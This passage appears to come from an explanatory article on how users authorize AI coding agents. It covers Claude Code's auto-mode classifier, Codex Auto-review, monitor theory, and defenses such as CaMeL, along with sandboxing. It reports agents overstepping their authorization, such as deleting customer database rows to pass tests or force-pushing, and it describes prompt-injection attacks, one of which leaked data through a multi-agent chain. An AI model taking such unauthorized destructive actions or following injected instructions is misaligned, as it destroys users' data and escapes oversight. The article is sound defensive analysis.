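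The experiment also counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The classifier's high score therefore probably doesn't come from blocking indiscriminately.

Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database, which is roughly what happened in run B. But users choose their own mode, and some may choose manual approval because the work is risky.

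An independent study by Yan, as summarized in *Let the Agent Do It?*, also found that people had explicitly approved most of the agent actions that went too far. The study had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods.

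### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of single permission requests. This could suggest that people review larger proposals more carefully, and therefore that a person who approves a whole script has considered it carefully.

The 39% shows that many users read plans and react to them, but rejecting a plan is often a way of editing it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan or choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change. Someone who wants one more step added counts as rejecting the plan, even if she sees no danger in it. Users may also reject plans more often because plans more often have something wrong with them, whereas a request to list the files in a folder rarely does.

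In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in while an agent is working because it has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan shows whether the agent has understood the task, so it gives people something they are used to judging.

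A workflow script is harder to read than a plan in ordinary English, and the user has to open it first. The 39% figure does not measure how often users reject scripts. Even if users read scripts as closely as plans, they would be judging the approach. The approach in run B was sensible, so the developer had no reason to send it back.

Prompts might work better if there were fewer of them. In Claude Code, a user can write an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt for certain commands even in auto mode. She could choose to be asked only about database commands. These rules match the text of a command, so a command that is worded differently can easily fail to trigger them by accident. Anthropic warns that a rule for `git push`, which uploads changes to a shared copy of the project, doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same from another folder.

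### How the classifier reads authorization

In auto mode, Claude Code still applies permission rules first. It then lets agents read files and edit the project without review, with a few exceptions. It sends most other actions to the classifier.

Because of this order, the deletion in run B would probably have gone ahead without reaching the classifier. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every shell command or every Python script, but a rule that allows `psql` is not on the documented list. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends all such rules, but the user has to turn it on.

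The classifier would probably have blocked the command if the command had reached it. By default, the classifier is supposed to stop Claude from deleting a resource that holds data if Claude didn't create it in that session and the user didn't name it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If that check flags an action, the model reconsiders it at greater length. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent could mislead it, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's commands, since a web page or file could contain instructions from an attacker.

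The drawback is that if an agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

The classifier treats any action the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, even if the action serves her goal. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction. By this standard, "fix the cause" would not authorize deleting customer records, even if the developer had typed it herself.

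Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorized. The system missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the agent was about to do something dangerous, such as deleting something or force-pushing (overwriting a project's shared history), but wrongly treated the action as authorized. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's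 instructions, but found no rewording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

People make the same mistake when they argue that whoever approved a script approved everything it caused. The classifier made it despite instructions to check whether the user's consent covered the action, so the mistake must be easy to make.

Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but says it is arguably a step backward for people who carefully approve every action. The August experiment suggests that few people do this for long. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

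### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can use. When Codex requests an action outside those limits, a second agent decides in the user's place whether to allow it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, actions that the sandbox already allows run without review.

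*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., April 2026) reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

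Auto-review thus approves an even larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do, which is another reason not to judge a reviewer by its approval rate. On artificial test cases, it refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's request and 99.3% of actions where hidden instructions had hijacked the agent. The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of attack and falls to 90.2% when other kinds, such as destructive deletions, are included. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not very serious. These results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because Anthropic used real cases.

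Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In tests, both people and AI systems misled it into approving commands. It also isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

The user can approve an action that Auto-review refused, but her approval covers only that exact action, for one more try. The reviewer then considers the action again, with her approval as part of the evidence, and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

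### What Claude Code counts as the user's permission

A classifier can't give approval in the sense used here, but it has to work out what the user's decisions permit. Anthropic's documentation has rules for this, and several of them effectively answer whether approving a program also approves what it does.

In Claude Code's auto mode, approving a workflow doesn't exempt its agents from review. According to Anthropic, a classifier reviews each subagent's task before the subagent starts. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same rules and reviews as those in the main session. When it finishes, the classifier reviews its work and report, and Claude Code adds a warning to the report if the classifier finds a problem.

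The check at the start exists because a subagent's instructions can come from another agent. Inside the subagent, they look like a message from the user, so everything in them would seem to have the user's permission.

Workflow scripts raise the same problem. Under Anthropic's rule, the prompt that a script passes to `agent()` doesn't count as a user request when the classifier reviews the subagent's actions, because Claude Code marks the prompt as text that the script computed. The repair prompt in the developer's script would therefore not, by itself, give the repair agent any authority, even though she read it and approved the script.

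This is stricter than the description rule, which counted the plain instruction to delete `backups/` as approved. The classifier would not treat that instruction as the user's. The stricter rule still makes sense for auto mode, because no one may have read the script and some prompts contain text that didn't exist at launch, like the list of failing tests. If the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually tries something else or the user has to step in, but if it wrongly allows one, the team could lose its data.

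The user can clear many blocks, but not all, by telling Claude that an action is allowed. She has to name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch that Claude would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. Her approval covers one action unless she says the approval is a standing one.

Silence doesn't count as permission for the most destructive commands. If Claude tries to erase the user's home directory in auto mode, for instance, the terminal normally shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If the user doesn't answer before the countdown ends, Claude Code refuses the command.

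The rule most relevant to source code and its effects concerns commits, which record changes in a project's history. Suppose the developer asks Claude to commit a new version of the file that controls her team's automated tests, and the new version would send a password to an outside server whenever the tests run. The classifier blocks the commit, even if committing the file wouldn't start the tests. According to Anthropic, clearing the block "requires naming the execution effect, not only the commit or push." Under this rule, asking for this exact change to the source doesn't authorize what it will do when it runs.

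The classifier is supposed to follow these rules, but it didn't always do so in the 52 cases. The rules also apply only to the actions that reach the classifier. But the engineers who wrote them had to decide how far a user's approval extends in a product people use daily, and they mostly limited it to what the user had described.

Claude Code's Code Mode setting, in which Claude writes code that uses its tools, is an exception. In auto mode, the classifier reviews this code once, before it runs, and doesn't review the individual tool calls inside it. Permission rules can still block a call, though Anthropic warns that Claude can write some commands in forms that the rules don't match. With Code Mode on, approving the code therefore does approve most of what it does when it runs, and the classifier has the same difficulty as a person at the launch prompt in judging from the source what the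 code will do.

### Agreeing to large runs in advance

The ultracode setting, which has Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task, differs from the rule on commits in that turning it on "already opts you in to large runs," according to Anthropic. Claude Code normally warns the user when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or seems likely to use more than 1.5 million tokens. The warning doesn't stop the run, and it doesn't appear when ultracode is on.

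This is reasonable as consent to the size and cost of a run. The user knows she is asking for more agents, the tokens come out of her own allowance, and she can turn the setting off. The setting doesn't relax the checks on what each agent does.

But ultracode also removes the one launch prompt that a user in auto mode would otherwise see. A user who agreed to pay for more agents hasn't said whether she wants to see what Claude will ask them to do. Anthropic could drop the warning about size and still show her the first script.

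## Approving limits on what a program may do

Reading a script doesn't tell the developer enough about what its agents will do, and approving each action produces more prompts than most people read carefully. She can instead approve limits on the run, which are set in advance and enforced by something other than the program or its agents. For example, she might let the agents change files in `src/` and nothing else, and rely on other software to block the rest, so that she doesn't have to predict what they will try.

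In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, two of which apply directly to agents. *Least privilege* means that a program or user has only the access the job requires. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object, according to *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a web page that quotes the paper.

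Run B violated least privilege because an agent assigned to repair network calls could also delete customer records. A rule against `psql` commands would have been a weak remedy because it would not have provided complete mediation. The agent could still have deleted the records with a short Python program.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a step that would break the rule. Firewalls work this way. The monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or would have done in a different run. A rule therefore has to meet three conditions:

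1. Each run either obeys the rule or breaks it, whatever happens in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing it does later can put that right.
3. A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties, and they forbid something bad from happening. One example is "no agent deletes a customer record". Another is "no agent sends a message after reading a private file". To enforce the second rule, the monitor only has to record whether an agent has read such a file.

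A promise that something good will eventually happen is not a safety property. Schneider's example is a promise that every customer who pays will receive the service. The seller can still deliver while a customer is waiting, so the monitor never reaches a step where the promise has been broken. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else in the meantime, but the seller can then do nothing. Similarly, a monitor could stop the developer's script from starting more than five repair agents, but it couldn't make the tests pass.

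Secrecy itself can't be enforced either, but for a different reason. Suppose a program reads a password and displays "done". If it would have displayed "done" for any password, the message reveals nothing about the password. If it displays "done" only for passwords that begin with A, anyone who sees the message learns the first letter. The message is the same in both cases, so whether it leaks anything depends on what the program would have displayed in other runs. Designers instead enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no messages after the program has read the password, which prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

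*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes monitors that can also suppress or insert actions, and so can enforce some promises by supplying a missing step. This wouldn't help with the tests, because nobody knows in advance which step would make them pass. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes work on monitors that can see some actions but not prevent them. In Schneider's own example, no monitor can guarantee that a user waits at most ten seconds for a file, because it can't stop time from passing.

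### How CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies these ideas to agents. It protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Simplified, CaMeL handles it like this:

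1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but none of the user's files, writes a program:

```python
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=fetch(title))
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The planning model never sees the notes.
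3. A second model, the reader, finds the title and the address in the notes. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't make it send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it gets their label.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients and the address came from notes that an outsider could have edited, the interpreter refuses to send the email or asks the user.

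Willison proposed separating the two models in 2023, but Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that separation alone isn't enough. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the program, but can replace Bob's address with another, and the program would then send the document there. The labels are meant to prevent this.

A program that uses models is much easier to predict under CaMeL. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new action. A reader could list the possible actions, as with the program that sorted messages into three folders.

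### What later tests found

CaMeL provides strong protection with a modest drop in task completion. Debenedetti and colleagues reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. AgentDojo contains 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, along with attacks on them.

Other tests of CaMeL found greater drawbacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's protection came from runs that also failed to complete the user's task. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, the program usually looked up the information and then stopped before doing what the user wanted. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a typical task took nearly three times as many tokens with CaMeL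 as with no defense.

These tests used different models and adapted the software in different ways, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But the planning model has the difficult task of writing a complete program without seeing any of the data, and weaker models do it badly.

A program fixed in advance can also allow too many actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports two attacks that succeeded against CaMeL with its policies turned off. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool, so the file's instructions could trigger any of them. A reviewer who approved this program would have known as little about what it would do as one who approved a script that only tells an agent to tidy up a folder. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

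Because the plan is a program, software can also analyze it before it runs, and can check some of the promises that Schneider's monitors can't enforce. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates CaMeL's program into a diagram of states and checks every path through it. One of its rules is that an agent that opens a security ticket must eventually resolve it or pass it on. If a path breaks the rule, the model gets a description of that path and rewrites the plan.

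The system caught all seven unsafe plans that its designers wrote to test it, while a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the designers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express. The check shows that the plan includes a call to the tool that resolves tickets, but it doesn't show that the tool will work. The check also depends on CaMeL's restricted version of Python, which excludes open-ended loops like the developer's repair loop.

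### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, but the developer's script starts dozens. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the guarantee can fail when agents give each other work, even if CaMeL protects each of them.

Three agents were asked to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. One agent read the database, one coordinated, and one sent messages. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated everything in that request as its user's instructions. The messaging agent sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker.

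The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and refuses any call whose instructions depend on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without any defense, although attackers who adapt to a model usually succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks.

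On a separate set of industrial tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate of those two by less than one further point. This kind of limit therefore seems to reduce success less as models improve.

The developer's script pastes the test agent's report into the repair agent's prompt, which multi-CaMeL forbids, so an instruction hidden in a customer's record could reach the repair agent through an error message. Peters-Gill and colleagues would pass the report as data that the repair agent's planning model can't see. That works for forwarding a summary but poorly suits debugging, where the next step depends on the contents of the error message. It also wouldn't by itself have prevented the deletion in run B, which the agent chose without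 an attacker's influence.

### Limits that an agent can use up

Some limits depend on how often something has already happened. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing such limits. In its main example, an agent may email the public part of a private report to Alice once. The rules require the text to come from a program that removes the private fields, and the address to match the one in a particular directory. Both the user's list of permissions and the application's list must allow the email. The system counts the attempt before it calls the mail tool, so even a failed attempt uses up the permission.

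The part of Agenra that makes these decisions is written in Lean, the same proof-checking language that Santos-Grueiro used for commit-time authorization. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues proved that every action it allows has permission on both lists, and that no permission is used more times than its limit allows. The proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time, so sixteen agents working at once would have to queue. They also assume the surrounding Python code carries out exactly the call that Lean checked, and that each tool does only what is in its description. In one test, a tool's description left out some of its effects, and the system allowed an undeclared deletion.

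People also change limits over time, which can go wrong in unexpected ways. Suppose an agent has two permissions, the first to delete file B once and the second to delete file A once, and the system uses the first one that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the second doesn't cover B, so the same job fails. The agent can also now delete A twice, which the original permissions didn't allow.

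Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built a check for such mistakes. Of the 51 revisions they wrote, it certified all 21 that kept existing jobs working and none of the 30 that didn't. But passing the check doesn't establish that a revision is safe. For example, a revision that raises the email limit from one to two passes because every old job still works, but it also lets the agent send the report twice. Someone still has to decide whether a second email is acceptable.

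In trials with the model Qwen, attacks led to 15 unauthorized emails in 20 runs without limits and none in 20 runs with them. As Schneider's result would suggest, the limits prevented leaks but could not make the agent complete its task. It delivered the report properly in only 5 of 20 runs, with or without limits.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading has long relied on limits that apply while a program is running, whatever anyone checked beforehand. The market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that stop an order from reaching an exchange if it would put the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. These controls apply regardless of why a program placed the order.

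The trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012 when its software ran without such limits. On August 1, the firm began using new trading software, but a technician had failed to install the new code on one of eight servers. On that server, a signal meant for the new code activated an old function that the firm had stopped using years earlier. According to the SEC's 2013 order, the software made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

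The failure was partly that the eighth server wasn't running the code Knight meant to run, which comparing hashes would have revealed. But Knight's engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated the old function there too. People diagnosing a fault in a hurry can easily misjudge it.

A working limit would have helped Knight even while its staff were wrong about the cause of the unwanted trades. The account that collected those trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that would stop orders. Like the instruction that the PocketOS agent ignored, the limit didn't block anything. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating the market access rule.

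Money is easier to limit than most things an agent can affect. A broker can add up the value of its orders, but harm to a database has no similar total, because losing one record may matter more than losing a thousand others.

### Approving future changes to a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the maker has developed them. Ordinarily, the maker needs a new review before making a significant change. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without another submission.

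According to the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to extend it to new scanners if the program reaches a stated accuracy on their images. Using the program to look for tumors would be a different purpose and would normally need a new review.

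This is close to what the developer wants, because the FDA approves a range of changes without seeing any of them. But the FDA expects specific changes and a test for each, so a plan to "fix the cause" of any future problem would be too vague. The FDA also relies on the maker to follow the plan. It can inspect the maker and punish violations, but no software blocks an unplanned update the way a market access control can immediately reject an order.

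### New limits for the migration script

The developer's team can make run B impossible without changing the script. Claude Code has a mode that blocks every tool nobody has approved in advance, but this wouldn't be enough. The agents need permission to run the tests, and running the tests executes whatever code is in the project, including code that an agent has just written. An agent could put the deletion in a test file and carry it out by running the tests.

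As Anthropic explains, permission modes don't determine what an action can reach once it runs. Sandboxes do, so preventing run B takes a sandbox. The team could run the whole workflow in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network settings:

| What the agents may do | What prevents them from doing more |
| :- | :- |
| Change files in `src/` | The rest of the project is read-only inside the container |
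| Read and change a temporary copy of the customer database | The container holds neither the shared database nor its password |
| Connect to the service that runs the model | A firewall outside the container blocks every other address |

The repair agent can still decide that records without a country code are the problem and delete them all, but only from the temporary copy. The tests then pass and the loop ends, as in run B. The tests fail when the team reruns them with a fresh copy, and the developer learns that the repair didn't work. The other two teams lose nothing if the container and the firewall work as intended.

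The developer also knows much more about what she is approving. She can't predict the agents' edits, but she knows the worst they can do during the run is ruin a folder and a copy of a database, both of which the team can restore.

The run can still produce a harmful change. Suppose the repair agent edits a file in `src/` so that the program skips any customer without a country code. The tests now pass on a fresh copy too. If the team merges the change, those customers stop receiving invoices. The agent stayed within its limits, so the team has to catch the mistake in code review. But the new line looks sensible to a reviewer who doesn't know that some real customers have no country code.

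### Too broad, too narrow or missing

Limits are hard to write. After two decades of work on application security, Willison still finds the permission system of Amazon's cloud service confusing, so he is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to write policies. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including those hidden deep in the system. The first version of Agenra's rules for the report didn't require the text to come from the program that removes private fields. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from earlier trials, those rules allowed five emails with the wrong text.

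The container avoids part of this difficulty because the team lists what the agents can reach, and everything else is off limits by default. If the team leaves something off the list, a job will probably fail.

A model could also write the limits. In *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model turns the user's request into a contract of permitted effects before the agent reads any outside text. None of 949 attacks on AgentDojo or 400 on another benchmark succeeded, and the agent still completed 77% and 83% of the tasks while under attack. But unless the user reads and understands the contract, she has approved only her own request, not the limits the model derived from it. A list of permitted effects is probably easier to judge than a program.

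Approving a broad limit can amount to blanket approval again. Someone had approved the rule allowing database commands in run B as a limit, but it permitted actions that nobody on the team would have accepted. The container also permits countless actions, but the team can undo any of them.

Limits that are too narrow block useful work. In one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues' system stopped 301 of 303 harmful tasks, but also 54 of 56 harmless ones. Its overall score was 84.4%, the same as that of a simple text filter that blocked all 359. The system is designed to refuse in uncertain cases. It made no mistakes on 190 other cases where it had a detailed record of what the agent had done, so some of the unnecessary refusals came from too little information. People who face repeated refusals may also loosen the rules, as many Claude Code users have done to avoid prompts.

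Even well-chosen limits can't ensure that a permitted action is the right one. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a case in which a user tells an agent to make a payment according to a document that an attacker has changed. Several defenses, including CaMeL, fail to prevent this attack. The user authorized a payment but left its details to the document. A limit on the amount would reduce the loss. A list of approved accounts would prevent it, but only if the user already knew whom she meant to pay.
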